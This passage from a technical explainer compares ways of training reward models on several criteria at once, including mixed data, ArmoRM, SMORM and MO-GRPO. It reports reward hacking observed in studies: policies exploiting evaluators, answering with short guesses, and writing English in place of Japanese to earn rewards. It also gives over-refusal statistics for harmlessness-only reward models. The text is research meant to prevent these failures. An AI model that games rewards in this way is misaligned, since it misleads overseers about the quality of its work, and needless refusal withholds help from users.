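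The three main designs are to mix the preference pairs and train a reward model that gives one score, to train one model that gives a separate score for each criterion, and to train separate evaluators and combine their scores only when training the policy.

### One score from mixed data

Mixing changes only the training data. The developer shuffles the pairs for both criteria together, and the reward model learns a single score with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The labels don't record which criterion each one is for.

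The two-weight scorer shows what to expect. When it trained only on harmlessness labels, with a noisy reading of harmlessness, it ended with a weight of 0.39 on harmlessness and −0.37 on helpfulness. Suppose half of the labels now measure helpfulness instead, on the same kind of pairs. The two equations become

$$2w_A - 0.6\,w_B = 0.2, \qquad -0.6\,w_A + w_B = 0.2$$

and the weights are about 0.20 on harmlessness and 0.32 on helpfulness. The scorer no longer penalises helpfulness, but its weight on harmlessness has halved, because one number has to fit two sets of labels that often disagree.

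Tanwar and Atanasova found something similar in their mixed reward models. The table compares these models with the single-criterion ones, again averaging over 18 models of each kind. Do Not Answer is another set of requests that a model should refuse.

| Test | Better response | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard | Stronger model's answer | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
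| XSTest, safe requests | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |

In the first four rows, the mixed models avoided the inversions of both single-criterion models. In the last two rows, they still preferred the wrong response more than half the time, so including harmlessness data did not guarantee correct ranking of refusals. The researchers tested only one mixture, and a larger share of harmlessness data might have changed this.

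They also measured how much of the single-criterion models' ability the mixed models kept. Let $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ be the sets of test items that the helpfulness-only, harmlessness-only and mixed models get right. *Behavioural retention* is the share of items that at least one single-criterion model gets right and the mixed model also gets right:

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

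If the two single-criterion models together get 90 items right, and the mixed model gets 54 of those right, its retention is 0.6.

Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks, ranging from 0.33 for Do Not Answer to 0.87 for offensive requests. On helpfulness tasks it averaged 0.57, ranging from 0.24 for LLMBar Neighbor to 0.96 for AlpacaEval Hard. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves simple habits but weakens subtler abilities.

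These averages probably exaggerate the loss. Retention compares the mixed model with an imaginary evaluator that is right whenever either single-criterion model is right. On refusals the two single-criterion models nearly always disagree, so one of them is nearly always right, and retention is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy. On dangerous requests, for example, retention is 0.43 and accuracy is 41.6%. The low retention on LLMBar Neighbor is even less worrying, since the harmlessness-only models probably did well there by scoring polished answers lower.

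On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models did almost as well as the models trained only on helpfulness, averaging about 50% compared with 51%. On the harmlessness tasks, they scored 61%, while the models trained only on harmlessness scored 71%.

The accuracy lost to mixed training may also shrink as models grow. On held-out comparisons, the smallest mixed SmolLM2 model, with 135 million parameters, was about 6 points less accurate than its single-criterion counterparts. The gap was about 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, but the SmolLM2 results fit those of Bai and colleagues, whose larger reward models handled mixed data better.

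The mixed models' smaller margins also fit the halved weight in the two-weight scorer. Smaller margins are a problem only if some criteria lost a larger share of their margin than others.

### A score for each criterion

To learn to score each criterion separately, an evaluator needs training data with a rating for each one. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) released 37,000 samples rated for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They hoped the ratings would keep a model from learning to prefer long but unhelpful responses. In the rice example, the curt answer would get a high rating for correctness and a low one for verbosity, and an evaluator could learn from both.

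Named ratings can still overlap. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the follow-up data set, the top rating for correctness required a response to have no false information and no necessary details missing. An accurate but incomplete answer would therefore lose points for correctness, so the rating mixes accuracy with completeness before any model trains on it.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used ratings like these to build ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 separate scores. They built it in four steps:

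1. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that already gave a single score, and froze it.
2. They added a layer with 19 outputs and fitted it to ratings from eight data sets, including ratings for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, chosen so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference data set.
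4. They trained a small network, called a *gate*, to read the prompt and decide how much weight each score should get. It learned from ten sets of preference pairs while everything else stayed frozen.

The final score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

where $r'_i$ is a score after the verbosity correction and $g_i$ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

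Suppose only safety and helpfulness matter. For a dangerous request, the gate gives safety a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1. A refusal that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets a total of 0.82, while an answer that scores 0.1 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness gets 0.17. For a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, the gate reverses the weights. Both responses are safe here, so each scores 0.9 for safety, and their helpfulness scores stay the same. The refusal now gets 0.18 and the useful answer 0.81. The harmlessness-only reward models failed to distinguish between these two kinds of request.

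However, the gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so safety can have a low weight even when a harmless question gets a dangerous answer. With a safety weight of 0.1, a response to the rice question whose safety score fell from 0.9 to 0.1 would lose only 0.08 points overall. The evaluator might give the response a low safety score and still rank it first.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat pairs and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Because the original model stayed frozen, its internal representation must already have contained information that the single score didn't use well. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate, since ArmoRM was also trained on additional data.

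### Training the shared representation

ArmoRM's 19 scores all depend on a representation that an earlier training run had fixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained the representation as well. Their method, SMORM, adds two outputs to one language model. One gives an overall score and learns from preference pairs, while the other gives a score for each rated quality. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

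$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})\right] + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{q} - q\|^2$$

Here $q$ is the list of human or model ratings for a response, and $\hat{q}$ is the list that the reward model predicts. Both losses adjust the same underlying network. The ratings should train it to distinguish qualities that a preference label combines into one judgment. The preference pairs, which are much more plentiful, should improve its general ranking of responses.

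The researchers prove a link between the two outputs. If $r_s$ is the overall score and $r_m$ is the average of the separate scores, then

$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$, provided that the ratings, taken together, do not correlate negatively with the overall preference. The inequality says little about any one criterion. With $c = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and an overall score of 3, the average must be at least 1, but separate scores of 3, 3 and −3 would satisfy that. The proof also assumes limits on the size of the representation, so a large enough $\varepsilon$ will always make the inequality true. It is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

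The experiments are more persuasive. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, SMORM's overall score reached 71.0% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.2% for a model trained on the pairs alone. Accuracy on safety rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, adding the preference pairs raised the accuracy of the average of the separate scores from 66.0% to 79.9%.

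Some of these gains could come from having more data. To check this, Zhang and colleagues converted ratings into preference pairs so that both outputs were trained on the same responses. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the separate scores still improved from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% with UltraFeedback. That supports their explanation, although the ordinary versions were little or no better than guessing.

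They also tested whether a policy could exploit the reward model. They trained reward models on one dataset and policies on prompts from another. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality. They also tried picking the best of up to 405 responses.

With the Gemma model, SMORM's gold score rose throughout both tests. The score for ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length, rose when picking the best response but fell when training a policy, so separating one known bias was not enough. A pair of separately trained reward models, one for overall preference and one for the rated qualities, improved steadily during policy training. But when picking responses, it did worse than the overall reward model alone, which the researchers attribute to the weaker model for the rated qualities.

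SMORM's overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the separate scores, which suggests that the ratings help mainly by improving the shared representation. With the stronger Mistral model, ordinary reward models did not show clear reward hacking on the new prompts either, so SMORM had less to prevent.

This is good evidence that joint training can make an evaluator harder to exploit. It is weaker evidence that joint training prevents the loss of a particular criterion, because the gold score was also a single number. Accuracy could fall while the gold score rose if the gold reward model gave accuracy too little weight. HelpSteer2 also has no rating for harmlessness, the quality most likely to conflict with the others.

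### Are the separate scores really separate?

ArmoRM's 19 scores may not measure 19 different things. Wang, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, which is why they added the correction.

Removing verbosity may leave the scores closely related. Suppose the helpfulness and correctness scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with verbosity and 0.9 with each other. After subtracting the part of each that verbosity predicts, their correlation is

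$$\frac{0.9 - 0.8^2}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx 0.72$$

The correction also depends on the reference data. As Lamparth and colleagues showed for length penalties, a score that no longer correlates with length on one set of responses may still correlate with it on a policy's responses.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues later trained policies on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which they describe as highly correlated (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an equal mix of the three, all the scores rose, from 55–63 to 77–81 out of 100. Changing the weights during training made little difference, giving an average of 79.5 compared with 78.9 for the equal mix.

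This result has two possible explanations. Correct answers may tend to be more helpful and coherent, in which case the scores should correlate. Or all three scores may reflect one general impression of quality, so that a confident, well-written mistake gets high marks for correctness. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it used ArmoRM both to train the policies and to test them.

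A tester can use HelpSteer2's ratings to check whether the correctness and coherence scores measure different things. The test needs pairs of responses with very different ratings for correctness and similar ratings for everything else. If the correctness score is higher for the more correct response no more often than the coherence score is, it doesn't measure correctness specifically.

### When a large score hides a small one

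Separate scores can lose their effect when a developer adds them together, even if each score is accurate. This is a particular risk with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several responses to each prompt. GRPO adds up the scores for each response, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training favours that response.

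Suppose four responses get scores for accuracy and style, measured relative to the average. Each accuracy score is 1 or −1, and each style score is 5 or −5.

| Response | Accuracy | Style | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Sum after scaling each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, stylish | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Accurate, plain | 1 | −5 | −4 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Inaccurate, stylish | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0.78 | 0 |
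| Inaccurate, plain | −1 | −5 | −6 | −1.18 | −2 |

Training on the sum favours the stylish but inaccurate response and discourages the plain but accurate one. This happens even though the developer gave both criteria the same weight, because style scores have five times the spread of accuracy scores. The advantage correlates at 0.98 with style and only 0.20 with accuracy.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that this happens in general. When the scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. They fix this by dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding, as in the last column of the table, so that accuracy and style have equal influence. Xia and colleagues apply the same principle by comparing responses separately within each group of rubric criteria.

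The researchers tested MO-GRPO on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to write simple English, which could get an excellent score for Japanese readability. A language-model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

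When translating into Chinese, the same Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of cases before training, 68.7% after ordinary GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. With a large penalty for using the wrong language, the failure rate fell to 1.2% after GRPO and 0.6% after MO-GRPO. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time, and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time. Most of the damage therefore came from the combination of unequal scales and a faulty readability score, and correcting that score removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage.

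Equal scaling can also stop a policy from improving. In a test with a general reward model and a reward for appropriate length, MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right result when two rewards conflict. They acknowledge that giving rewards equal influence is a poor choice when safety matters more than style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

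Overlapping scores create a further problem. Suppose a developer scales four scores equally. Helpfulness, correctness and coherence have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and each has a correlation of −0.3 with harmlessness. The MO-GRPO paper's formula for the correlation between a score and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

where $K$ is the number of scores, $Z_i$ is the sum of score $i$'s correlations with the others, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. For harmlessness this gives $0.1/\sqrt{7.6} \approx 0.04$, and for each of the other three about 0.91. The combined score still prefers the more harmless of two otherwise equal responses, but training on it would hardly make the policy more harmless. If the correlations with harmlessness were −0.5, the result would be about −0.20, and training would tend to make the policy more harmful.

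### When one reward is easier to earn

Scaling doesn't help if one reward is easier to get. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained language models to solve math problems, giving one point for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Both rewards were accurate, and short correct solutions existed.

The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The accuracy measure, pass@4, counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.

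| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

When the two rewards were added together, the policy learned to guess an answer without working it out. MO-GRPO did no better, because a difference in scale between the rewards didn't cause the problem.

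If a right answer and a short response each earn one point, guessing can score higher than working through the problem. A guess that is always short and right 10% of the time averages 1.1 points. Working through the problem gives a right answer 55% of the time and a short response 10% of the time, so it averages 0.65 points. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with two rewards, any rule that treats the rewards alike will eventually favour the easier one, even if the policy works through most problems at first.

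Giving brevity less weight is not a reliable solution. Suppose none of eight responses is correct and two are short. GRPO gives each short response an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity is worth 0.5 points or 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. So on problems the policy can't yet solve, it learns only to be short.

Their solution is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct:

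$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{brief}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the calculation above, guessing now earns 0.1 on average, and working through the problem earns 0.325. Compared with a policy trained on correctness alone, the trained policy kept most of the accuracy and gave answers that were 44% shorter.

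The researchers choose which reward acts as the condition by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. They chose correctness this way in every setting they tried. But a small change doesn't prove that a reward measures what people want. The method also assumes that one reward is primary, and it is not clear which should be when the criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness.

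Yuan and colleagues found a similar collapse when training with three rewards, for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length limit. Wrong answers that were short and correctly formatted earned two of the three points. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

Their method changes the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward that is low compared with the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.10 while formatting and length average 0.95, and all three rewards are equally variable and improving at the same rate. With the default settings, the weights become about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A wrong answer that is well-formatted and of the right length then earns about 0.4 points, while a correct answer that is poorly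 formatted and too long earns about 2.6.

On three mathematics tests, the Qwen model averaged 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. But formatting scores were lower with changing weights, averaging 70.2% compared with 94.4% with equal weights. With equal weights, a method that scales each reward separately gave 52.5% accuracy, so scaling prevented much of the loss here, unlike in the brevity experiment. A different base model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved even with equal weights, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

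Like Rubric Dropout, none of these remedies can restore a criterion that no score responds to.

### What joint training costs

Joint training needs labels for every criterion, and detailed human ratings are expensive. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated responses, while developers can often find hundreds of thousands of ordinary preference pairs. SMORM needs far fewer ratings than ArmoRM. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM model matched ArmoRM's 90.4% average on four RewardBench categories with 20,000 rated samples, compared with ArmoRM's 585,400, although it also started from a newer Llama model.

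A joint evaluator is also harder to change. If a developer revises the definition of harmlessness, training on the new labels changes a representation that every other score depends on. The developer has to include the old data in that training and retest every criterion. With separate evaluators, the developer can replace the harmlessness evaluator and leave the others unchanged.

Separate evaluators are therefore the better choice when criteria change often, or when a program can check one of them reliably. They also suit a criterion that should act as a condition, like correctness in the brevity experiment, because the developer can apply it directly instead of relying on a reward model to learn it. For very small reward models, separation avoids the loss of accuracy that Tanwar and Atanasova measured. However, the developer has to run an extra model on every response, and a weak evaluator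 can make the combined score worse.

The developer needs to know how each separate evaluator affects the other evaluators' criteria, even though it doesn't have to be good at judging them. The harmlessness scorer from the earlier example had a weight of −0.37 on helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness scorer with a weight of 1 brings the total to 0.63, which fixes the inversion. With a weight of only 0.3, the total is −0.07, and the combined reward still penalises helpful answers even though one of the two scorers was trained to reward them.
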